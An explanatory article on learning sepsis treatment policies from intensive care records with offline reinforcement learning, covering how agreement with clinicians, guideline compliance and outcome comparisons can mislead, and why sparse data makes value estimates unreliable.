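# How treatment policies learned from past records can match clinicians and still fail

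## How a treatment policy is learned from past records

A treatment policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, for every condition a patient may be in. Doctors already use such rules, and written guidelines record parts of them. For about a decade, computer scientists have also tried to compute them from hospital records using reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions whose results may appear only much later. In offline reinforcement learning, the program learns from a fixed set of records and tries nothing new on patients. The resulting policy is hard to judge because it can match what clinicians did in most recorded decisions and still act badly in the rare, severe cases where a wrong dose does the most harm.

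Researchers have tried this most often on sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (2026) reports that sepsis affects over 1.7 million adults a year in the United States and accounts for more than a third of hospital deaths. Besides treating the infection, doctors give fluid through a vein, usually a salt solution. In more severe cases they also give vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by tightening the blood vessels. Clinicians still debate how much fluid to give and when to start vasopressors, according to Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*. They also have to make these decisions repeatedly, and a dose given at eight in the morning affects the patient's condition when they choose the next one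 at noon.

### The records

Treatment policies are learned from records that hospitals keep routinely. Much of the sepsis work uses MIMIC (the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), a family of databases from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-III Clinical Database* (Johnson, Pollard and Mark, 2016) describes the third version, which covers over forty thousand patients who stayed in the hospital's critical care units between 2001 and 2012. It contains vital signs recorded roughly once an hour, laboratory results, drugs, caregivers' notes and deaths, including deaths after discharge. Researchers anywhere can use it for free after taking a course on protecting human participants and signing an agreement not to try to identify anyone. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) describes its successor, which covers 94,458 intensive care stays by 65,366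 people between 2008 and 2022. There is also a Brazilian counterpart, PhysioNet's *Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care Brazil (MIMIC-BR)* (2026).

Clinicians chose each dose in the records for their own reasons, not as part of an experiment. Zhao (2026) notes in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that the sickest patients receive different treatments for reasons that the record captures only in part. Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence. What would Illich say?* that the outcomes aren't neutral either, because earlier decisions helped to bring them about.

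### The AI Clinician

Much later work builds on *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018). The researchers took 17,083 admissions of adults with sepsis from MIMIC-III and used 80% of them to build a policy and the rest to choose among candidate models. They ran the final test on a separate set of 79,073 admissions to 128 intensive care units across the United States. They divided up to 72 hours of each stay, around the estimated onset of sepsis, into four-hour blocks and described each block with 48 variables, including vital signs, laboratory values and the patient's earlier illnesses.

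In reinforcement learning, a *state* is the summary of a patient's condition on which the policy bases its decision. Komorowski and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to sort all the blocks into 750 groups of similar blocks. Each group was one state, so the policy did not distinguish between patients in the same group. Two further states stood for death and discharge. An *action* is what the policy can choose, in this case a dose of fluid and a dose of vasopressor for the next step. Each had five levels (zero, and four ranges that each covered a quarter of the nonzero doses clinicians had given), which makes 25 combinations.

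The *reward* is the number that scores the outcome. It was +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care and -100 if not, with no reward before then. The reward came this late because extra fluid can improve blood pressure and urine output within hours and still harm the organs later, as Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) argued in reply to critics in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. A program that earned points for blood pressure might learn to give too much fluid.

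A *policy* here is a table that gives one of the 25 actions for each of the 750 states. The clinicians also had a policy, called the *behaviour policy*, which is how often they chose each action in each state. Nobody wrote it down, so researchers have to estimate it from the records it produced.

This method assumes that what happens next depends only on the patient's present state and the action taken, not on how the patient got there. It therefore does not distinguish a patient who has spent a day in state 212 from one who has just entered it. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged that the recorded data only partly represent a patient's true condition.

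### Value, and how it travels backwards

To compare policies one needs a single number for each. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give the standard definition of the *value* of a policy π as the expected sum of discounted rewards:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The AI Clinician used 0.99. Over a full 72 hours, or 18 blocks, a final reward of 100 then counts for about 84 at the start, so a late death counts nearly as much as an early one. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over the courses that patients would take if π chose their treatment. Most of the difficulty in offline learning arises because clinicians, rather than π, chose the treatments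 in the records.

The Q-value, $Q(s,a)$, is the same sum when treatment starts in state $s$ with action $a$ and follows the policy from then on. The best action in a state is the one with the highest Q-value.

To estimate these values, Komorowski and colleagues first counted how often patients moved from each state to each other state after each action, and turned the counts into probabilities. They dropped transitions that occurred fewer than five times, so that the policy could choose only among treatments that clinicians had used with some frequency. They also left out patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment, since stopping a dying patient's drugs would otherwise have counted as an attempt to save him. Then they ran policy iteration, which begins with a random policy, works out the value of every state under it, switches each state to the action with the highest estimated value,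 and repeats until the policy stops changing. The result is the best policy for the estimated transitions, but whether it is also best for patients depends on how well those transitions describe them.

Other programs skip the table of transitions and learn Q-values straight from the recorded steps. The classic method is Q-learning. Each recorded step consists of a state $s$, an action $a$, a reward $r$ and the next state $s'$, and the program uses it to adjust one estimate:

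$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Suppose a patient in state $s$ gets a moderate amount of fluid and no vasopressor, and four hours later is in a better state, $s'$. The stay is not over, so the reward is 0. Suppose also that the current estimate is 40 for that treatment in $s$ and 80 for the best action in $s'$. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target is 0.99 × 80 = 79.2. With a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way towards the target, from 40 to about 43.9. The estimate rises because the treatment was followed by a state with good prospects. The 80 was learned in the same way from later states, and ultimately from the rewards of +100 or -100 at the end of each stay. After many passes through the records, even the estimates for the first doses reflect the final outcomes.

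The maximum in the formula is where things can go wrong. It runs over every action in $s'$, including those that clinicians hardly ever chose there, and for those the estimate is little better than a guess. If one of the guesses is much too high, it wins the maximum, and the update carries the error back to earlier states. In a video game the program would soon try the overrated action, see it fail and lower the estimate. A fixed set of records gives it no such chance. (To score the clinicians' own policy, Komorowski and colleagues used a sister of this update, with the value of the action that clinicians actually took next in place of the maximum.)

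Four methods for dealing with the problem recur in this literature. Behaviour cloning trains a model to predict and copy the recorded action, without estimating values. Conservative Q-learning adds a penalty that lowers the estimated values of actions that the records do not support. Batch-constrained Q-learning takes the maximum only over actions that a model of the clinicians' behaviour rates as likely. Implicit Q-learning computes its targets from recorded actions alone, giving more weight to those that turned out better. Zhao grants that the conservative and implicit versions reduce guesswork beyond the data, but neither can recover a causal effect that the data do not identify.

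### What has changed since 2018

*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) lists the methods that have succeeded the AI Clinician's table of states: deep Q-networks, which replace the table with a neural network, and decision transformers, which treat a patient's stay as a sequence to continue, much as a language model continues a text. In *ClinSDT* (October 2026), a language model encodes clinical meaning and a separate policy model picks the treatment.

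The task has stayed much the same, and often the database has too, but the details vary more than the label "sepsis treatment" suggests. *Offline Deep Q* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026) again uses MIMIC-III, with 5,000 patients for training and three levels of each drug instead of five. It uses a discount factor of 0.7 to emphasise short-term effects. With that factor in the AI Clinician's design, the +100 reward for survival would be discounted to about 0.2 at the start of a full-length stay. A policy that is best under one of these definitions need not be best under the other.

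The order of events within a time block also matters. If a study averages a patient's blood pressure over four hours and pairs it with the drugs given in those same four hours, the "state" may already include the drugs' effect. Emory University's *Time for an AI checkup* (2026) reports that Shengpu Tang and colleagues found a timing misalignment in the large majority of papers that applied reinforcement learning to sepsis over the last decade, including their own. In their simulations, policies with this flaw recommended too much or too little treatment in nearly half of patient states. Testing on data with the same misalignment doesn't reveal the flaw, so the policies still score well.

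### Why nobody simply tries the policy

Reinforcement learning had its best-known successes in simulators, where a program can fail a million times without harming anyone. Jiang and Xie explain why that does not carry over to patients. An online algorithm tries whatever decisions it rates as promising, and many of its early ones will be bad because it has little data. An accurate simulator would solve this, but human biology is hard to simulate, so the algorithm would have to experiment on real patients.

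A finished policy no longer needs to experiment, so researchers could in principle test it in a randomised trial, as they would a new drug. But they need grounds for thinking it safe before the first patient enrols, and such trials are scarce. University of Cambridge's *How can we… use AI to support clinical decision-making in intensive care?* (2026) reports 86 published randomised evaluations of machine learning systems of every kind in real clinical settings, worldwide, up to 2024.

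A patient's record shows the dose the clinician gave and what followed, but not the dose that would have been best. Researchers therefore cannot score a policy by counting its mistakes, as they do with an image classifier, whose test images come with the right answers. They use two substitutes instead. *Agreement* is the share of recorded decisions in which the policy would have chosen what the clinician chose. *Off-policy evaluation* uses records made under one policy to estimate the value of another.

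Komorowski and colleagues offered evidence of both sorts in 2018. They estimated the value with importance sampling, which gives more weight to recorded patients whose treatment resembles the new policy's. They built 500 models and kept the one whose policy had the highest lower confidence bound. On the separate test data, that policy's median estimated value was 84.5, against 56.9 for the clinicians. Survival at the end of a full 72 hours has a value of only about 84 after discounting. Shorter stays are discounted less, but a value of 84.5 still implies very few deaths, whereas 16.4% of these patients died in hospital. Either the policy would have saved nearly everyone or the estimate was too high, and critics soon disputed the evaluation.

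Komorowski and colleagues also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the policy's, and that it rose as the doses moved further away in either direction. This dose-response pattern would be persuasive if the doses had been assigned at random, but clinicians chose them. A patient who is deteriorating quickly may get doses far from the policy's and die from causes other than the doses. Komorowski and colleagues called for prospective trials in the study, and in their 2019 reply they described the system as a proof of concept, nowhere near ready for use as a medical device.

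In the same study, patients received a vasopressor dose very close to the one the policy recommended 58% of the time, and a fluid dose close to the recommended one about 36% of the time. But clinicians gave vasopressors only 17% of the time, and the policy would have given them 30% of the time. If these percentages all count the same blocks of time, then in at least 53% of blocks clinicians gave no vasopressor and the policy recommended none. Those blocks would account for nearly all of the agreement on vasopressors.

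## Measuring agreement with clinicians and guidelines

In the AI Clinician study, a policy that never gave vasopressors would have matched the clinicians in 83% of decisions, compared with 58% for the AI Clinician itself. That policy would still be unacceptable, because it would withhold the drugs from patients in shock. Agreement is easy to compute and doesn't require estimating what would have happened with other doses, but a high figure can come almost entirely from obvious decisions.

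### What counts as a match

The simplest measure is exact agreement, which counts only identical actions. For a policy π and $N$ recorded decisions it is

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[\pi(s_i)=a_i\right]$$

Here $s_i$ is the patient's state at decision $i$ and $a_i$ is the clinician's action. The term after the sum is 1 if the policy's action matches the clinician's and 0 otherwise. A policy that differs from the clinician by one dose level therefore scores the same as one that differs by four.

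The result also depends on where researchers draw the boundaries between dose levels. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) puts the boundaries for fluid at about 50, 213 and 520 ml per four hours. If a clinician gave 45 ml and the policy recommends the next level up, which begins at 50 ml, they count as disagreeing. If the policy recommends the top level, it counts as agreeing with a clinician whether they gave 600 ml or three litres.

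Policies that choose doses on a continuous scale almost never match the clinician's dose exactly, so researchers allow a tolerance. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) treats the fluid and vasopressor doses as two coordinates and counts a match when the policy's point lies within a set distance of the clinician's. A looser tolerance gives a higher agreement figure for the same policy. The figure also depends on the units. In the paper's data, clinicians changed the fluid dose by an average of 648 from one four-hour block to the next and the vasopressor dose by 4.34, each in its own unit. If researchers calculate the distance from the raw doses, a tolerance that suits fluid will accept almost any vasopressor dose.

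Many policies give a probability to every action instead of naming one. Researchers can then average the probability that the policy gave to the clinician's action, or measure how far the policy's probabilities as a whole lie from the clinicians'. The usual measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_b \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_a \pi_b(a\mid s)\,\ln\frac{\pi_b(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}$$

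Here $\pi_b$ is the estimated behaviour policy. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

Suppose clinicians treat 90% of patients in some state, and the policy treats with probability 0.6. If the policy's more likely action counts as its choice, exact agreement is 90%. The average probability that the policy assigns to the clinician's action is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58, and the KL divergence is about 0.23. Exact agreement doesn't show that the policy would leave 40% of these patients untreated if it drew its actions from its own probabilities. A perfect copy of the clinicians' probabilities would also have an exact agreement of 90%, because clinicians do not all do the same thing in this state.

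The measures can rank the same two policies differently. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (Wanjari, 2026) compared implicit Q-learning on MIMIC-III with a variant that lowers the reward for treatments unlike those in the records. The original matched clinicians in 68.68% of decisions and the variant in 64.16%. The original also gave the clinician's action a slightly higher average probability (0.574 against 0.568). By KL divergence, however, the variant was a little closer to the clinicians (0.0052 against 0.0057).

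Researchers disagree about whether higher agreement with clinicians is better. Yan and colleagues mark it as better in their results, while Wanjari takes the variant's lower agreement as a sign that it departs from clinicians' choices in order to improve on them. Either could be right, since a policy that always copied clinicians could not do better than they do, but the agreement figure can't show whether a departure is helpful or harmful.

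All these measures score one decision at a time, but a patient receives a whole sequence. If a policy has a 90% chance of agreeing with clinicians at each of 13 decisions, independently of the others, it will agree throughout the stay for only about a quarter of patients. Real figures are much lower. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), Gottesman, Johansson, Komorowski and colleagues learned a sepsis policy from MIMIC-III, where stays averaged 13 four-hour blocks. Among 3,855 test patients, an average of 25 were treated as the policy recommended from beginning to end. The researchers also tested a policy that always chooses the clinicians' most common action in each state, which is as close as a fixed rule can come to matching them. It matched only 167 complete stays, and those averaged 6 blocks.

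### A thousand invented patients

Suppose clinicians decide once, for each of 1,000 patients, whether to treat. They leave all 900 mild cases untreated, and 5% of them (45 patients) die. They treat all 100 severe cases, and half die, bringing the total to 95 deaths. Suppose also that 90% of the severe patients would have died without treatment. Nobody could learn this from the records, because every severe patient was treated. Methods that estimate a policy's value from the same records lack this information too.

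Policy A treats nobody. It agrees with the clinicians about every mild patient, which is 90% of cases, but 135 patients die under it, 45 mild and 90 severe. Policy B treats all the severe patients and also 120 of the mild ones, for whom the treatment happens to be harmless. It agrees with the clinicians in 88% of cases, and deaths stay at 95. Policy A therefore scores higher on agreement, even though 40 more patients die under it than under Policy B.

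A quick safeguard is to work out the agreement of a policy that always picks the commonest action. Here the commonest action is no treatment, so that policy is A itself, and its 90% reflects no skill at all. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, builds a similar comparison into the score:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The observed agreement is $p_o$, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the policy chose each action as often as it does now but ignored the patient's condition. For A, both are 0.90, so kappa is 0. For B, $p_e$ is 0.22 × 0.10 + 0.78 × 0.90 = 0.724, and kappa is about 0.57.

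Kappa ranks B above A, but it still counts a needless treatment and a fatal omission as equal errors. Consider Policy C, which treats none of the mild patients and only 50 of the severe ones, chosen without regard to their chances. Its agreement of 95% and kappa of 0.64 are both higher than B's. Yet 115 patients die under Policy C: 45 mild patients, 25 severe patients it treats and 45 severe patients it does not treat.

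| | Policy A: treats nobody | Policy B: treats all severe, 120 mild | Policy C: treats half the severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall agreement | 90% | 88% | 95% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Agreement on mild patients | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| Agreement on severe patients | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Average of the two groups | 50% | 93% | 75% |
| Deaths | 135 | 95 | 115 |

Splitting agreement by severity shows the problems with A and C. A plain average of the two groups also ranks the policies correctly, because it raises the weight of the severe patients from a tenth to a half. This is partly luck, since rare states are not always dangerous. With hundreds of states, it makes sense to report agreement by how often a state occurs as well as by severity, because a severity score alone would not identify patients who have an unusual combination of readings but are not among the sickest.

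Splitting agreement by action instead shows how often the policy treats when clinicians treated, and how often clinicians treated when the policy treats. For B, these rates are 100% and 45% (100 of 220). A reader could tell from the 45% that B treats far more often than clinicians do. The extra treatment does no harm in this example, but it might with a vasopressor.

Breakdowns like these have exposed faults in real policies. Gottesman and colleagues found that policies learned from sepsis records tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high scores on SOFA, the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, which rates organ dysfunction from 0 to 24. Such patients usually receive aggressive treatment, so these policies share Policy A's fault. The researchers also trained a policy that could decide only when to intubate (put a breathing tube into the windpipe). It intubated noticeably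 more often than clinicians did because it had learned to identify patients who needed more care, but intubation was the only treatment it could choose. The excess disappeared once the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to its choices.

Tan and colleagues map how often clinicians and a policy choose each of the 25 dose combinations, with one map for SOFA scores below 8 and another for 8 and above. Clinicians' choices cluster at low doses in both groups. The policy mostly withholds treatment in the less sick group, and gives moderate fluid and uses vasopressors selectively in the sicker one. This pattern is plausible, and doctors can inspect it in more detail than a single percentage would allow.

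Measuring agreement separately for each group of decisions can also fail to help when a group combines very different decisions. Wanjari reports "extreme action agreement" as a safety measure, with 98.42% for implicit Q-learning and 97.86% for the variant. Extreme actions here include giving no treatment as well as giving very high doses of both drugs at once. No treatment is common, and the highest doses of both drugs together are presumably rare. If 98% of the extreme decisions were to give nothing, a policy could miss every high-dose decision and still score 98%. Separate figures for the two would show how often the policies match clinicians on high doses.

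Wanjari also measures agreement in the last few steps of each stay, where the variant scores 86.39% and the original 75.02%, although the original agrees more often overall. Wanjari interprets a match at the end of a survivor's stay as a sign that the policy has learned how to bring a patient to discharge, and a match before a death as a sign that it has recognised a crisis. The second interpretation is doubtful, because a clinician's last doses before a death may have been the best available, too little, or too late, and copying them raises the agreement score equally in each case. Separate figures for survivors and for patients who died would at least show how much each group contributed to the variant's 11-point lead.

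### Agreement with a written rule

Guideline agreement is the share of recorded states in which the policy's action satisfies a written clinical rule, whether or not it matches the clinician's action. A policy may copy a clinician who overlooked the rule. It may also follow the rule where the clinician had good reason not to, for instance by giving fluid for low blood pressure to a patient whose failing heart cannot cope with it. A rule may specify only the direction of a dose change, so that a policy complies whether it raises the dose slightly or tenfold.

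The compliance rate depends heavily on which states are counted. Suppose the rule for the thousand patients is "treat severe cases". Any action complies with the rule in mild cases, so Policy A complies in 90% of all states. If we count only the states where the rule requires treatment, A complies in none.

Yan and colleagues use a measure of the stricter kind, the *appropriate intensification rate*. It is the share of moments in which the policy increases treatment, counting only moments when the patient's blood oxygen saturation is below 92% or urine output is below 0.5 ml per kilogram of body weight per hour. Both thresholds come from published guidelines on sepsis and kidney injury. The table shows this rate and agreement with clinicians, within a dose tolerance, for five of the policies they trained on MIMIC-III. Some of these policies have a "guardian", a filter that steers learning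 away from states and treatments unlike those in the records.

| Policy | Agreement with clinicians | Appropriate intensification |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative Q-learning | 0.789 | 0.130 |
| A variant of conservative Q-learning | 0.827 | 0.039 |
| Conservative Q-learning with guardian | 0.909 | 0.305 |
| Model-based constrained policy with guardian | 0.549 | 0.448 |
| Model-based constrained policy without guardian | 0.00004 | 0.496 |

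Conservative Q-learning agreed with clinicians in nearly four out of five decisions, but it increased treatment in only 13% of the moments when this rule called for it. The variant agreed more often but increased treatment in even fewer of those moments. Adding the guardian to conservative Q-learning raised both rates, so there is no fixed trade-off between them. But nobody could have predicted the intensification rates from the agreement rates.

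Yan and colleagues give no intensification rate for the clinicians, who may also have raised doses at only a minority of these moments, so the table does not establish that conservative Q-learning neglects deteriorating patients. The rule is also rough. A patient with low oxygen saturation may need oxygen or a change in ventilation, but these policies control only fluids and vasopressors. Giving more fluid would count as appropriate under the rule, even though it could make the patient's breathing worse.

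A policy could also score a perfect 1 by raising the dose every time, so a good score may mean little. The policy in the last row of the table has the highest intensification rate of the five, 0.496, yet it almost never agrees with clinicians and its doses vary widely. Its average change from one block to the next was about 12 times the clinicians' for vasopressors and 76 times for fluid. Doses that went up and down at random might well rise about half the time, which would give a similar rate. (The study's appendix puts the model-based policies without a guardian below 0.05 on this measure, which contradicts the 0.496 in the results table.) To interpret the rate, one would need to know how often the policy raises treatment when neither oxygen nor urine output is low.

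### Deaths where care matched the policy

Some researchers link agreement to outcomes. They reason that if patients did better when their clinicians happened to do what the policy would have done, then the policy must be good. Komorowski and colleagues reported this pattern for the AI Clinician, with the lowest mortality where clinicians' doses matched the policy's.

For the thousand invented patients, comparing mortality when care matched a policy with mortality when it differed ranks the two policies in the wrong order. Care matched Policy A for the 900 mild patients, of whom 5% died, and differed from it for the 100 severe patients, of whom 50% died, so A looks very good. Care matched Policy B for 780 mild and 100 severe patients, of whom 89 (about 10%) died, and differed from it for 120 mild patients, of whom 5% died. Mortality was therefore about twice as high when care matched B. Adjusting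 for severity would leave nothing to compare for A, because care matched it for all the mild patients and none of the severe ones.

Li, Liu and Kang (2026) made this kind of comparison in *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance*. They learned a policy for adjusting the intensity of herbal treatment in patients whose bowel disease was in remission. At visits where the clinician's choice matched the policy's, 70.0% of patients were in remission at the next visit, compared with 59.6% at the other visits. The policy raises the intensity as a marker of bowel inflammation rises, but the researchers note that clinicians usually keep the intensity fixed. If clinicians mostly matched the policy when inflammation was low, the matching visits would include more patients who were likely to stay well anyway. Li and colleagues say the policy needs prospective evaluation before routine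 use.

Gottesman and colleagues tested the reasoning by plotting mortality against the difference between the dose their learned policy recommended and the dose the patient received. The plot had the familiar U shape, with mortality lowest where the difference was zero. They also got U-shaped plots for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable.

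For the policy that never treats, the difference between the recommended dose and the dose given is just the dose given. Sicker patients get higher doses and die more often, so mortality rises with the difference. The other two curves look alike because of how the researchers divided the doses into levels. Most doses are small and a few are enormous, so when each nonzero level holds a quarter of them, the typical doses in the lower three levels are close to zero on the scale of the plot. Unless a policy recommends the top level, its distance from the clinician's dose is again roughly the dose given. Levels of equal width would avoid this, but then nearly all the decisions would fall into the lowest few, and each higher level would hold very few of the sickest patients. Gottesman and colleagues advise against such plots and prefer to have expert clinicians check whether a policy makes sense.

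A regression can go further than a plot by adjusting for how ill the patients were. Tan and colleagues trained four policies that differed only in their reward. For each patient they averaged the distance between the policy's doses and the clinician's over the whole stay, and related it to death in hospital:

$$\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 d_i + \boldsymbol{\beta}^{\top}\mathbf{X}_i$$

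Here $p_i$ is patient $i$'s probability of dying and $d_i$ is the average distance in standard deviations. $\mathbf{X}_i$ holds the patient's baseline age, SOFA score, other illnesses, blood lactate, shock index (heart rate divided by systolic blood pressure) and ventilation status. In MIMIC-IV, $\beta_1$ was between 0.48 and 0.50 for three of the policies and 0.31 for the fourth. A coefficient of 0.48 means the odds of death were about 1.6 times as high for each additional standard deviation of distance. Tan and colleagues chose this method because their policies were optimized for different rewards, so they could not be compared by estimated value. They call the results associations, not causal effects.

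They also ran the regression for a random policy, a control that the U-shaped plots usually lack. Its coefficient for mortality in MIMIC-IV was -0.01, so distance from an arbitrary policy does not predict death once the regression has adjusted for baseline illness. This does not rule out confounding for the learned policies, because their recommendations, unlike the random policy's, depend on the patient's condition. Adjusting for a SOFA score from the start of the stay also cannot account for a patient who deteriorates on the second day.

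Other outcomes in the same data were less reassuring. Each additional standard deviation of distance from the random policy was associated with shock resolving about 4 hours sooner and with more days alive and free of organ support. Taken literally, this would mean that patients recover faster when their doctors avoid randomly chosen doses. The difference is more than half as large as the 7.8 hours that Tan and colleagues found, in the opposite direction, for their own preferred policy. A likelier explanation is that distance from the random policy partly measures how little treatment a patient needed, because a patient who receives neither drug is in one corner of the five-by-five grid of doses, far from most random picks.

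Tan and colleagues repeated the analysis on 4,404 patients from Amsterdam. The random policy's coefficient for mortality was 0.24 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.37). Because a random policy uses no information about the patient, better recommendations cannot explain this association. The most likely explanation is differences in illness that the adjustment missed. The four learned policies had coefficients between 0.31 and 0.60 in the same hospital, and the regression cannot show how much of those associations has the same cause.

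## Finding the states where the records are too thin

Learned policies recommended minimal treatment for the sickest sepsis patients, which Gottesman and colleagues attribute to a gap in the records. Many of these patients die despite aggressive treatment, so the algorithm assigns that treatment a low value. It has no data on what happens when such patients go untreated, so it can rate an option that clinicians rarely or never choose above treatments with known poor results.

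Suppose 70% of the patients in a severe state die despite high doses of both drugs. With rewards of +100 for survival and -100 for death, high doses have a value of about -40 there. If the learner starts every estimate at 0 and no patient in this state went untreated, the estimate for no treatment is still 0 at the end of training. Zero is higher than -40, so the policy withholds treatment, even if nearly all these patients would die without it.

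*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017) compared a learned policy with physicians' treatment in three ranges of SOFA score and found a similar divergence. Physicians seldom gave vasopressors to patients with scores up to 15, and the policy followed the same pattern. Above 15, the policy no longer resembled physicians' treatment, probably because there were very few data points, and the paper warns against relying on it for those patients.

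### The best of many poor estimates

A learner that picks the action with the highest estimate tends to favour actions with few records, because their estimates vary most. Suppose usual care in some state saves 50% of patients, and the records contain enough of them to make that estimate accurate. Clinicians have also tried ten other doses there, on three patients each, and every one of these doses truly saves only 30%. The chance that a given rare dose shows at least two survivors in three is

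$$3 \times 0.3^2 \times 0.7 + 0.3^3 = 0.216$$

Two survivors in three is a 67% survival rate, higher than the 50% under usual care. Each dose has a 0.216 chance of looking at least this good, so the chance that at least one of the ten does, and that the learner therefore chooses a dose worse than usual care, is $1-(1-0.216)^{10}$, or about 91%. Averaged over possible records, the learner would predict that about 73% of patients survive under its choice, when only about 32% would.

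Even with five patients for each rare dose, the chance that at least one dose looks better than usual care is still about 83%. (The AI Clinician's cut-off for rare transitions was also five.) With 30 patients for each dose, the chance falls to about 6%.

Many treatment studies have used a double deep Q-network, which tries to reduce this overestimation. Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications*, explain that one neural network picks the action and another estimates its value. But the second network is periodically copied from the first, so both overestimate a dose whose patients happened to do well. Training the two networks on different patients would bring the dose's estimated value close to its true 30% on average, but the first network would still pick the wrong dose.

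### Values for treatments nobody gave

In a table of counts, an analyst can see that a cell is empty. A neural network produces a value for every action in every state, even for treatments nobody in that state received, and the value doesn't show which those are. The network fills these gaps by generalising from other states. Most untreated patients in the records were only mildly ill and survived, so the network may predict similarly good results without treatment in a severe state where every patient was treated.

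The Q-learning update then passes the error back to earlier states. Suppose that in a state late in the stay, the best recorded dose has a value of 40, and the network assigns 95 to an unrecorded dose whose true value is 20. The update uses the higher value, 95. If patients reach this state through a chain of earlier ones, the state just before it gets a value of 0.99 × 95, or about 94. The state five blocks before the late one still gets about 90, when following the recorded dose would give 38. Over those 20 hours, the error shrinks only from 55 to 52.

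The error shrinks faster when fewer patients reach the state. If an action leads there one time in ten, only a tenth of the error goes into that action's estimate. But the learner will overrate whichever actions lead there most often, so even an action with hundreds of records can have a badly wrong value because of a later cell with few records. In the theory that Jiang and Xie set out, guarantees for value estimates likewise require the data to cover the states and actions that the new policy would visit.

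In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a policy uses such values freely. They trained a value model on 4,043 patients from MIMIC-III with updates that used only recorded actions, which keeps an inflated guess from spreading to the values of earlier steps. The model still gave a value to all 25 dose combinations, and Pei and colleagues note that those for rarely given treatments are extrapolations.

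They then tested a policy that always took the action with the highest of the 25 values. For each decision clinicians made for 500 test patients, they compared the probability of the clinician's action under the policy with its probability under a model of clinicians' behaviour. The two differed by a factor of more than 20 in 91.8% of decisions. In most of these, the policy must have chosen a different action from the clinician, since a policy that always takes one action gives every other action a probability of zero. The effective sample size, or the number of equally weighted patients that would give a similarly precise estimate, was 1.09. When the policy could choose only among eight draws from a model that imitates clinicians, the share of decisions with such large differences fell to between 47% and 48%. So training on recorded actions alone did not keep the policy close to the records,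 because it could still choose any of the 25 actions.

### Small departures add up

Even a policy that nearly always agrees with clinicians can take patients into unfamiliar states. If it has an independent 98% chance of agreeing with them at each of 18 steps, it agrees throughout for $0.98^{18}$, or about 70%, of patients. For the other 30%, it disagrees at least once. After that, the patient's condition reflects a dose that the clinician would not have given, and the 98% no longer applies, because it was measured only in states that patients reached under clinicians' care.

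A patient can also reach an unfamiliar state through actions that are each common. Suppose clinicians give a high dose of fluid in 30% of blocks, independently each time. Only about 7 patients in 10,000 would receive it six times in a row. A policy that always chooses the high dose would give every patient those six doses, although each single choice is common in the records. Yan and colleagues make this objection to methods that restrict only the actions.

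Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get for a program that copies an expert. Let the cost of each step lie between 0 and 1, let $C$ be the expected total cost over $T$ steps, and let ε be the program's chance of an error in states that the expert reaches. The bound is

$$C(\hat{\pi}) \le C(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

where $\pi^*$ is the expert and $\hat{\pi}$ the copy. To see where the square comes from, suppose the copy makes its first error at step $t$ and never recovers. It may then pay the full cost of 1 at that step and at every step after it. The chance of a first error at any given step is at most ε, so the extra cost is at most ε times the sum $T + (T-1) + \dots + 1$. That is $\varepsilon T(T+1)/2$, which grows with the square of $T$ and stays within the bound. With an error rate of 2% and 18 steps, the sum gives an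 extra cost of about 3.4 out of a possible 18. If each error cost only the step on which it happened, the extra cost would be 0.36.

The result's conditions limit how far it applies to doctors. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) states it for an expert who always acts the same way in the same state. Clinicians do not, so disagreeing with one is not always an error. The bound also describes the worst case, whereas a patient who misses one dose of fluid may be back on the usual course four hours later. And it covers only programs that imitate, while a policy that maximises estimated value is not designed to keep ε small.

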